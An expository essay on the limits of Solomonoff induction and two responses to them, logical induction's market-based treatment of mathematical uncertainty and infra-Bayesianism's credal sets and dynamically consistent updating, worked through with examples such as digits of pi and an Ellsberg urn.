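# Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism as responses to the limits of Solomonoff induction

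## Solomonoff induction and the two assumptions behind it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. It assigns a weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. Many researchers treat it as the ideal that practical learning methods approximate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor.

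Solomonoff induction assumes that the predictor has unlimited computing power and that the process generating the data is one of its hypotheses. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced in 2016, drops the first assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, drops the second. Both changes matter most for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because neither assumption holds for them.

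### The universal prior

Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses in place of a program. Most of what it prints will be worthless, but some random strings happen to be working programs, and short ones turn up more often than long ones, since a particular string of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write it as

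M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if no shorter prefix of it makes the machine print x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly with extra bits added to the end. The machine reads its program from left to right and never erases its output, so a finite program can print forever.

The predicted probability of a 1 after the string x is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose the data are a hundred 1s in a row. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2^(−100), whereas the program "print 1 forever" is short and fits every observation. The program therefore soon outweighs the fair-coin hypothesis, and M assigns a high probability to another 1.

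Some programs print x and then halt, or loop without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution. Solomonoff also proposed a normalised version, which rescales the two probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. The difference doesn't matter for most results, though one exception comes up below.

### Dominance and the error bound

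Although each program is deterministic, M covers probabilistic hypotheses too, because a program can treat the remaining coin tosses as its source of chance. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of all computable distributions (and some semimeasures besides). Each hypothesis ν gets weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so if μ is the true distribution, then for every string x

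M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. The constant is exact for the weighted average, but for M as defined by programs it is correct only up to a further factor, which depends on the choice of machine and not on x.

The error bound follows quickly. Dominance means that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, whatever x is. The expected value of that logarithm splits into one term per bit, and for binary data each term is at least twice the expected squared gap between M's probability for the next bit and the true one. Adding up over an infinite sequence gives

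total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2.

Hutter and colleagues state the bound in this form and credit it to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) instead gives K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The two bounds agree because the treatise adds the errors on both possible next bits, which doubles the total, and its constant accounts for the choice of machine.

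Leaving that constant aside, if an environment has a 100-bit description, M's expected squared errors add up to at most about 35 over an infinite sequence. Each probability that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such errors is below 3,500. A finite bound of this kind holds for every computable μ.

The guarantee holds only on average, and the convergence that follows from it holds with probability 1, so exceptions are possible. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) studies Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective statistical test for having come from μ. Earlier work had found such sequences for a fair coin on which M's predictions fail to converge. Saarinen extends this result to any computable distribution whose conditional probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The exceptions together have probability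 zero, and *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) had already given a predictor that has none, though it is not itself universal. The exceptions are therefore a fairly small flaw in the theory, and the two assumptions matter much more.

### Unlimited computation

Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs ever print x, and no procedure can always tell a slow program from one that will never print again. But one can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but one can't tell how far below M(x) it still is.

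Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such quantities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no algorithm can approach them steadily from below. If one could, a program could print 1s until the rising estimate for "another 1" passed one half, then print a 0 and start over. Its output would be a computable sequence on which M infinitely often gave the wrong bit a probability above one half, yet M is supposed to converge on every computable sequence. The predictions can therefore be approximated only in the limit, by estimates that may move further from the true value along the way.

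This is not a problem if M is only an ideal. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say that they want to understand good reasoning, and that a model can explain it without being possible to run. They object that this particular idealisation removes something they want to explain. Suppose a woman has written a program to print the digits of pi in binary and is offered a bet on the trillionth digit before the program reaches it. She knows the program but is unsure of its output. Solomonoff's theory cannot represent that uncertainty, because a hypothesis enters the sum together with everything it will ever print.

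Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory rules it out by requiring logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Logical uncertainty also matters outside mathematics. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a hypothesis gains credit under Bayes' rule according to the probability it gave to what happened, so a scientist who has not yet worked out what a theory predicts does not know how much credit to give it.

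### Realizability

The error bound contains K(μ), the length of a description of the true distribution, so it gives no guarantee when no such description exists. The assumption that the true environment has positive prior probability is called realizability, or a "grain of truth" in game theory. Hutter considers this assumption mild for Solomonoff induction because, he argues, an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines capture everything computable. Sterkenburg replies that computability is still an assumption about the world, and is hard to evaluate.

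Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd bits follow no computable law, not even a probabilistic one. (If the odd bits were fair coin tosses, the whole sequence would have a computable distribution and the usual theorem would apply.) A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but it is much less obvious that M would, because no hypothesis in its class describes the whole sequence.

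*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled the problem after it had been open for six years, and the answer depends on whether the predictor is normalised. The normalised predictor's probability for the correct even bit converges to 1. The theorem also covers any computable rule that predicts some bits of a sequence and makes no prediction for others. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a given sequence and all of them are correct, the normalised predictor's probability for the bits the rule predicts converges to 1, however irregular the other bits are. For each program that contradicts the rule, the proof cuts off the output at the first contradiction. The program then corresponds to one finite string, and the combined weight of such programs becomes negligible relative to M.

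Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of the repeating kind on which the unnormalised M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The missing probability belongs to programs that have printed the sequence so far but will never print another bit, and their share does not converge to 0 along this sequence. M's probability for the correct bit still stays above a fixed positive constant. Normalising does not change the ratio between the two bits' probabilities, so anyone who bets on the likelier bit will eventually bet correctly with either version.

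Solomonoff induction can therefore learn a pattern that covers only some of the bits, but it loses the bound on its total error when the sequence lies outside the hypothesis class. Lattimore and colleagues do not prove a rate of convergence, so their result has no counterpart to the figure of 35. They also leave open the case where the pattern in the selected bits is itself probabilistic.

### Agents inside their world

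Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for an embedded agent, the two assumptions are not close enough to true in practice, and they illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might have been. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect, so she is smaller than it.

Emmy cannot store an exact model of her world, because it would have to include an exact model of herself, which would be as big as she is. So her hypotheses don't include the true environment. She might get around this by storing a compressed description, such as the right physical laws and starting conditions. That would satisfy one assumption but violate the other, because she lacks the computing power to work out all the consequences. Like the woman with the pi program, she would be certain of the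 description but ignorant of most of what follows from it.

Self-reference adds a further difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road under construction while the builders, who can see the map, try to make it wrong, so no map will be accurate. Games between agents that predict each other have the same structure, and assuming realizability in them may be contradictory as well as unrealistic. A construction called reflective oracles resolves the paradoxes by randomising where a definite answer would refute itself, but agents that use it still need unlimited processing power.

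AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it generally cannot consider a world in which an AIXI agent is acting. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the theory defines rationality in terms of an agent far larger than anything that agent has to learn about. They are less worried that physics might be uncomputable.

### The defence, and the case against a universal prior

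Defenders of M have a good reply that does not assume realizability. They treat the hypotheses as competing predictors rather than candidate truths, and score each by logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Dominance then implies that on every sequence, computable or not, M's total loss exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant, which does not grow with the length of the sequence. For a predictor with a 100-bit description, the constant is 100 bits (again ignoring the choice of machine).

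Hutter's example is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The true distribution is outside M's class, but Laplace's rule, a short computable method, learns the bias from the observed frequencies. M does as well as Laplace's rule up to a constant. On this view, Demski and Garrabrant write, AIXI assumes that all possible algorithms are computable but need not assume that the world is.

The reply is correct but covers less than it seems to. It concerns only total loss, so by itself it would not settle the case of the repeating sequence, where M might offset its losses on the even bits with gains on the odd ones. A small loss also does not imply sound beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the weights on hypotheses can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages or hidden causes can be badly wrong. The reply covers even less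 for an agent that acts, because the known optimality results for AIXI's choices all assume realizability.

Sterkenburg raises a different objection to the reply. If the rivals are all computable predictors because only those methods could be used, then M could not be used either, since it is uncomputable. A cleverer construction could not fix this, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute its forecast at each step and choose a next bit to which it gave probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, so some rival predicts it perfectly, while the given predictor loses at least one bit at every step.

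Levin had avoided a version of this argument by enlarging the class of distributions until it contained M, but M's actual predictions are harder to compute than M itself, as the trick with the 1s and 0s shows. If more powerful predictors are allowed, the same argument applies at the higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

Solomonoff saw M as a gold standard for methods that people can run, but Sterkenburg doubts that it can serve as one. A computable approximation to M loses the guarantee of converging on every computable sequence, which was the reason for admiring M. And every computable method approximates M for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method. To address the problem of choosing a machine, Hutter proposes feeding in all existing scientific knowledge before the data, after which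 reasonable machines should differ less. That helps, but somebody still has to argue for which machines are reasonable, and Sterkenburg is right that such an argument looks much like an argument for one inductive bias over another.

None of this invalidates the theorems behind the K(μ)(ln 2)/2 bound and the constant-loss guarantee. But Putnam's argument shows that no computable successor can match every computable predictor on every sequence, so any guarantee for such a successor must either cover a narrower class of predictors or use a weaker standard of matching.

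## Logical induction: probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is, because a true mathematical claim follows from anything. A claim is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a reasoner who obeys the rules of probability must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The paper traces this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

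One repair is to enforce the rule only after someone has proved the implication. That permits uncertainty about the digit but doesn't determine what the probability should be in the meantime. A reasoner could be 99% sure of a 7 until the calculation finished without violating the repaired rule. Most people who haven't done the calculation would say 10%, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why that is a better answer.

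Garrabrant and co-authors responded with an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily. MIRI, the research institute where they worked, described the algorithm as theoretical in its announcement, *New paper*, and compared it with Solomonoff's theory rather than with methods that people use. Solomonoff described ideal reasoning about an unknown world, and logical induction is meant to do the same for unknown mathematics. Unlike Solomonoff's M, the algorithm is computable.

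### The criterion

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. Anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. But a bookie who has computed a digit of pi can do the same to anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookie's computing time and by counting the bookie as successful only if it can win an unlimited amount from a limited stake.

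In logical induction, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it must buy or sell shares. A price of 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" means a probability of 10%.

A deductive process is a computable procedure that lists more proved sentences each day. On day n, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Their paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, which at the time had plenty of evidence but no proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model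 Claude, proved it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. If such a database were the deductive process, a share in the Riemann hypothesis would now be worth exactly $1.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it produces a rule that sets the size of each order based on the prices so far, including that day's. The rule must be a continuous function of those prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the order. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation. If one is cheaper by δ, the trader buys δ shares of it and sells δ shares of the other.

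A trader's success depends on the value of its holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by elementary logic, with what the deductive process has listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. From then on, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever.

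A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, no remaining assignment makes both sentences false, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. The prices of undecidable sentences therefore have to be consistent with each other too.

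A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader is polynomial-time if the time it takes to produce its rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion, and the main theorem is that one exists for every deductive process.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

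The proof constructs a logical inductor from three subroutines, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker. Together they combine all the traders into one and then set prices at which the combined trader can't win.

The algorithm lists the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. To get a trader's orders for day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list.

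Some of these traders would run up unlimited losses, which could cancel out another trader's winnings in the total. Budgeter prevents this by taking a trader and a budget of b dollars and scaling down the trader's orders so that its total loss can't exceed b under any assignment compatible with the theorems so far. A trader that would never lose that much trades as before. Since an exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, its orders don't change if the budget is large enough.

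TradingFirm adds up the orders of every trader at every budget. The k-th trader with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b) and joins on day k. Together, the traders can lose at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b), which is $2. So if any trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too, because a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings outweighs a loss of $2. M dominates its hypotheses for much the same reason.

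MarketMaker then has to find prices at which TradingFirm gains almost nothing. Trial prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares TradingFirm would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and stopping at 0 or 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a cube (one dimension per sentence) to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, TradingFirm can only be buying a sentence if its price is already $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it, and can only be selling a sentence if its price is already $0. Neither trade can make money, whether the sentence turns out to be true or false.

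The fixed-point prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker tries sets of rational prices until it finds one at which TradingFirm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n under any assignment of truth values. The search always ends because TradingFirm's orders vary continuously with prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound.

TradingFirm's total gains over all days are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, TradingFirm would too, so no polynomial-time trader does.

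MarketMaker never uses the list of theorems, which affects prices only through Budgeter. A trader that keeps selling a proved sentence for less than $1 loses money under every remaining assignment and eventually uses up its budget. A trader that buys the sentence at that price risks nothing and can keep buying, so demand pushes the price up.

### Why trades must be continuous

Besides making Brouwer's theorem applicable, continuity rules out a trader that would exploit any computable market. Since the prices are computable, arithmetic can describe them, and a standard technique of Gödel's produces a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". The trader buys this sentence whenever its price is below 80 cents and sells it otherwise. If the price is 79 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid 79 cents for a dollar. If the price is 80 cents,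 the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for 80 cents. There is one such sentence for each day, so the trader can profit repeatedly, and it can wait for each bet to be settled before making the next.

So if traders could switch suddenly between buying and selling as prices changed, no logical inductor could exist. A continuous trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on precision, since a trader has access to the prices but can't react to arbitrarily small differences in them.

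### What the prices learn

The prices must reflect any pattern that a polynomial-time trader could use to make unlimited money. Most proofs about logical inductors describe a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For instance, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. Similar traders force the limiting prices to obey all the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

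A reasoner can get theorems right in the limit simply by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when a proof is found. Being right before then is harder. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" can be proved by running the program. This might take 1 day for the first input, 10 days for the second and 100 for the third. By the theorem on provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1, no matter how long after day n its proof is found.

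The proof of this result uses a trader that waits for a day n on which the nth sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents. The trader buys one share, holds it until the sentence is proved, and then starts again. It never has more than a dollar at stake and makes at least 5 cents each time, so the price can't fall below 95 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any threshold below $1. The theorem requires only that the sentences all be provable and that a polynomial-time algorithm can write them down.

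Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician Hardy's trust in Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before finding a proof.

Predicting the digits of pi requires learning frequencies, because most claims of the form "this digit is a 7" are false and no quick method picks out the true ones. According to MIRI, its researchers already had simple algorithms for learning frequencies and for recognising patterns in what is provable, but the two kinds seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction while looking for an algorithm that could do both.

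The Ackermann function grows so fast that the digits of pi at the positions it gives can't be computed in time. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" kept dropping to 7 cents, and a trader bought a share each time. If about one in ten of those claims were true, the trader would make 3 cents a share on average, though it would have to limit its stake in undecided digits at any one time to keep its possible losses bounded. Another trader could profit similarly by selling when the price was too high, so the price tends to 10 cents. When the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of that claim goes to $0 or $1.

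This theorem requires the claims to be true 10% of the time on every subsequence that a polynomial-time method can select, including methods that use the market's own prices. Otherwise, the digits the trader bought at 7 cents might be 7s less than 10% of the time. The theorem assumes only that the digits look random to methods with that much computing power, not that they are random.

The prices also have to be consistent with one another. For each position, exactly one of the ten claims "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" is true. If the ten prices added up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the digit became known and keep 5 cents. So the total settles at about $1, even while nobody can tell which claim is true.

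Good probabilities can look poorly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sequence that contains the claim that one distant digit of pi is even, then the same claim about another digit ten times, then about a third a hundred times, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, the right price is 50 cents throughout. But near the end of a long run of true claims, nearly all the claims priced at 50 cents so far have been true, and near the end of a long run of false ones, nearly all have been false. Their calibration theorem therefore guarantees only that if the proportion of true claims among those priced near 50 cents settles down, it settles near 50%.

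### The sentence about its own price

Discontinuous traders could exploit any market that allowed them by trading on the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If all traders are continuous, the sentence's price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. If the price kept falling to 75 cents, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader that bought more as the price fell further would profit. If it kept rising to 85 cents, the sentences for those days would be false, and a seller would profit.

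When the price is very close to 80 cents, it is sometimes slightly below and sometimes slightly above, and no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which. If 90% of the sentences were true, a trader could profit by buying them all at about 80 cents. The proportion of true sentences must therefore keep returning to around 80%, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask you to imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you a reason to believe it. Your probability is stable only when it is so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

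Agents that use reflective oracles can also handle self-reference, but a logical inductor does so computably. It also learns to trust its later prices. Roughly, conditional on its later giving a claim a probability above 95%, it now gives the claim a probability of at least 95%. These properties make it a better starting point than M for an agent that has to reason about itself, though it only makes predictions and doesn't choose actions.

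### What had to be given up

For the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of each particular case approaches $1, but the price of the general claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input converges to a value below $1. This is true no matter how many cases the deductive process has confirmed.

The trader responsible for this bets that the general claim is false. It spends 50 cents on shares in the negation when their price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25, and so on, so it never spends more than $1 in total. Since the general claim has no proof, there is always a possible truth assignment in which all the trader's shares pay out. If the price of the negation went to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares and exploit the market.

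Haim Gaifman, who studied probabilities on logical sentences in the 1960s, proposed a stronger condition: belief in a universal claim should approach certainty as the examples seen approach all the examples. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit. Hutter and co-authors proposed a probability distribution in 2013 that satisfies Gaifman's condition, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that it has no computable approximation.

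Given that choice, certainty about universal claims seems the right thing to give up. A method that nobody could run even in principle would be no improvement on M in that respect, and without coherence it would be hard to justify calling the prices probabilities. The loss is also smaller than it sounds. Suppose a program never halts, but no proof of this exists. The price of "it halts eventually" stays above 0 forever, but the price of "it halts within n² steps" tends to 0, as it does for any other computable time limit. A reasoner who only deals with finite stretches of time therefore loses little, though a mathematician who wants to know whether arithmetic is consistent loses more, because the price of "arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1.

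### Is polynomial time an arbitrary cut-off?

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't depend much on the convention of polynomial time, which counts a program that takes n^100 steps as efficient even though it is useless in practice. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition". In the algorithm, it matters only for the list of traders. Listing only those that finish within a constant multiple of n² steps would make the market faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns. A longer list would have the opposite effect.

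Some cut-off on traders' computing time is unavoidable, though. A trader with enough time to run the market's own algorithm could work out the exact price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents" before trading. It could then buy or sell one share accordingly and win every time, without needing a discontinuous rule. So no computable market is safe from all computable traders. Putnam's argument against a universal predictor has the same structure, and logical induction responds by narrowing the class of traders the market must withstand.

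Polynomial time is also a convenient limit because the timetable for checking sentences then makes little difference. If a polynomial-time method can list the sentences one per day, so that the nth is checked on day n, another can list them two per day, or n² of them by day n, and provability induction applies to those lists as well.

A harder objection concerns what counts as a pattern. In the comments on Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the philosopher David Corfield pointed out that mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it is analogous to something already proved, and asked whether the theory helped much to explain this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the logical induction paper, replied that if mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it, and the prices would have to become at least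 as accurate as those guesses. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists of sentences.

Benson-Tilsen's reply works for any habit of guessing that produces a long series of checkable predictions, but it applies much less to a single conjecture. In 2016, the theory did not specify a particular probability for the Riemann hypothesis, and two logical inductors could have assigned it completely different ones.

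## Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every claim, including claims about digits nobody will ever compute. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent leave the probabilities of some things unspecified. Kosoy and Appel developed it for agents that, like Emmy, are too small to hold a full description of their world.

Other agents cause the same problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine two players who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. If both players adopt strategies outside the class, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

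Kosoy and Appel propose using hypotheses that describe only part of the world. They presented this approach in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. They now call the notation of that series obsolete and refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025).

### A bet that every Bayesian accepts

Gelb begins with a thought experiment about two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of a yes. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which one to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

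Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet doesn't influence either. Whatever his distribution is, once he hears the question, yes or no must have a probability of at least one half. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents, by betting on the likelier answer, so he bets. But Omega knows how Bob would answer each question and asks one he would get wrong, if there is one. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or 47.5 cents a round.

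Gelb calls this a Dutch book, though in a looser sense than Ramsey's, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds. Bob could avoid it by supposing that his bet affects what is true or what Omega asks, but Gelb considers that an odd view of cause and effect.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, starts with the set of all distributions Bob might have had, and judges each plan by the distribution that is worst for it. If she plans to answer yes to both questions, the worst distribution is one in which Omega, whenever it can, asks a question whose answer is no, and she expects to lose 47.5 cents. Any other plan that includes a bet also loses on average under some distribution in the set. She refuses to bet because refusing is worth zero under all of them.

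The example assumes that Omega can predict everything Ingrid does. If she had a coin whose flips Omega couldn't predict and let it choose her answers, she would be right half the time and make an average of 5 cents a round. Kosoy and Appel don't give their agents such a coin. They treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or someone might be able to read it.

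### Credal sets and maximin

Ingrid's set is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that serves as one hypothesis. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and convex if it contains every mixture of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The interval from 0 to 1 represents complete Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent assigns no probabilities.

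The lower expectation of a payoff f under a credal set C is the smallest expected value that any member gives it:

E_C(f) = min E_P(f), over all distributions P in C.

Adding mixtures to a set to make it convex never changes this minimum, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under its components. When the agent's actions affect what happens, a hypothesis supplies a credal set for each policy, and the maximin rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation. Gelb states the same rule in terms of losses instead of gains, so the agent minimises the largest expected loss.

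In the half-predictable sequence, where every even bit repeats the bit before it, the natural hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability 1. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and in others they follow a rule that no computer could calculate. Suppose the agent is offered an even-money $1 bet on each bit. After seeing an odd bit, it can bet that the next bit will match. This bet wins under every distribution in the set, so its lower expectation is +1. Whichever side the agent takes on an odd bit, the bet is certain to lose under some distribution in the set, so its lower expectation is −1 and the agent declines.

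Daniel Filan asked Kosoy in a 2021 interview on his podcast AXRP why the agent shouldn't average over the credal set and then reason as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. An agent that can compute those predictions is in effect certain that the bits follow a law of low complexity. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief". If the average gave some odd bit a 60% chance of being 1, the agent would bet on 1, and an opponent who controlled the odd bits could win its money as Omega wins Bob's.

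### Why the agent can't just condition

A Bayesian who learns something new conditions on it. Conditioning every distribution in the credal set, the obvious extension of this rule, can make an agent abandon a good plan. An example uses an urn of the type Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961.

The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives $1 for being right.

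Before the draw, the plan to bet on black pays if the ball is black or yellow. There are 60 such balls whatever the proportion of black to yellow, so the plan is worth exactly 2/3 of a dollar. The plan to bet on red pays if the ball is red or yellow, and in the worst case there are no yellow balls, so it guarantees only 1/3. Black is the better plan because it is a hedge, since fewer black balls means more yellow ones.

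Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and conditions each distribution. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red, so the lower expectation of betting on black is 0. If all 60 are black, the chance of red is 30 in 90, so the lower expectation of betting on red is 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red, though beforehand it would have paid up to 33 cents to prevent the switch.

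adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, identifies two faults in this way of updating. One is that it ignores how well each distribution predicted the observation. An urn with no yellow balls made "not yellow" certain and an urn with no black balls gave it a probability of only 1/3, yet conditioning treats the two alike. The other fault is dynamic inconsistency, which is the change of plan itself.

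Kosoy and Appel correct both by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ. A scale factor λ records how probable μ made the observations so far, and a constant c records the value of the branches that the observations have ruled out. A set of triples (μ, λ, c) that meets some technical conditions is an infradistribution. Each triple gives a payoff f the value λE_μ(f) + c, and the lower expectation of f is the smallest such value. In an ordinary credal set, every λ is 1 and every c is 0.

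Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the update compactly. When the agent observes an event L, each member changes as follows:

(λμ, c) → (λμ restricted to L, c + λ × the expected payoff from outcomes outside L).

Let b be the fraction of black balls in the urn, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After "not yellow", the restricted measure has 1/3 on red and b on black. Yellow had probability 2/3 − b and paid $1, so the constant is 2/3 − b. The two bets are now worth

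black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, for every b;

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 at worst.

These are the values from before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The constant is essential because, with scale factors alone, black would be worth b, which is 0 at worst, and red would be worth 1/3, so the agent would still switch.

If a yellow ball pays nothing, every constant is 0. The bet on black is then worth 0 in the worst case and the bet on red 1/3, so the ranking reverses and red ranks higher. With these payoffs, red already ranked higher before the draw, because without the payment for yellow the bet on black is no longer a hedge.

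The last step rescales the values so that a certain payment of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payment of 1 is worth 1. This changes nothing in the first version of the urn and multiplies everything by three in the second, but it never alters the ranking. If a set has only one distribution, the constant is the same for every bet and so can't affect the choice. Rescaling turns the rest into ordinary conditional probabilities, which makes Bayes' rule a special case.

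### Payoffs that can no longer happen

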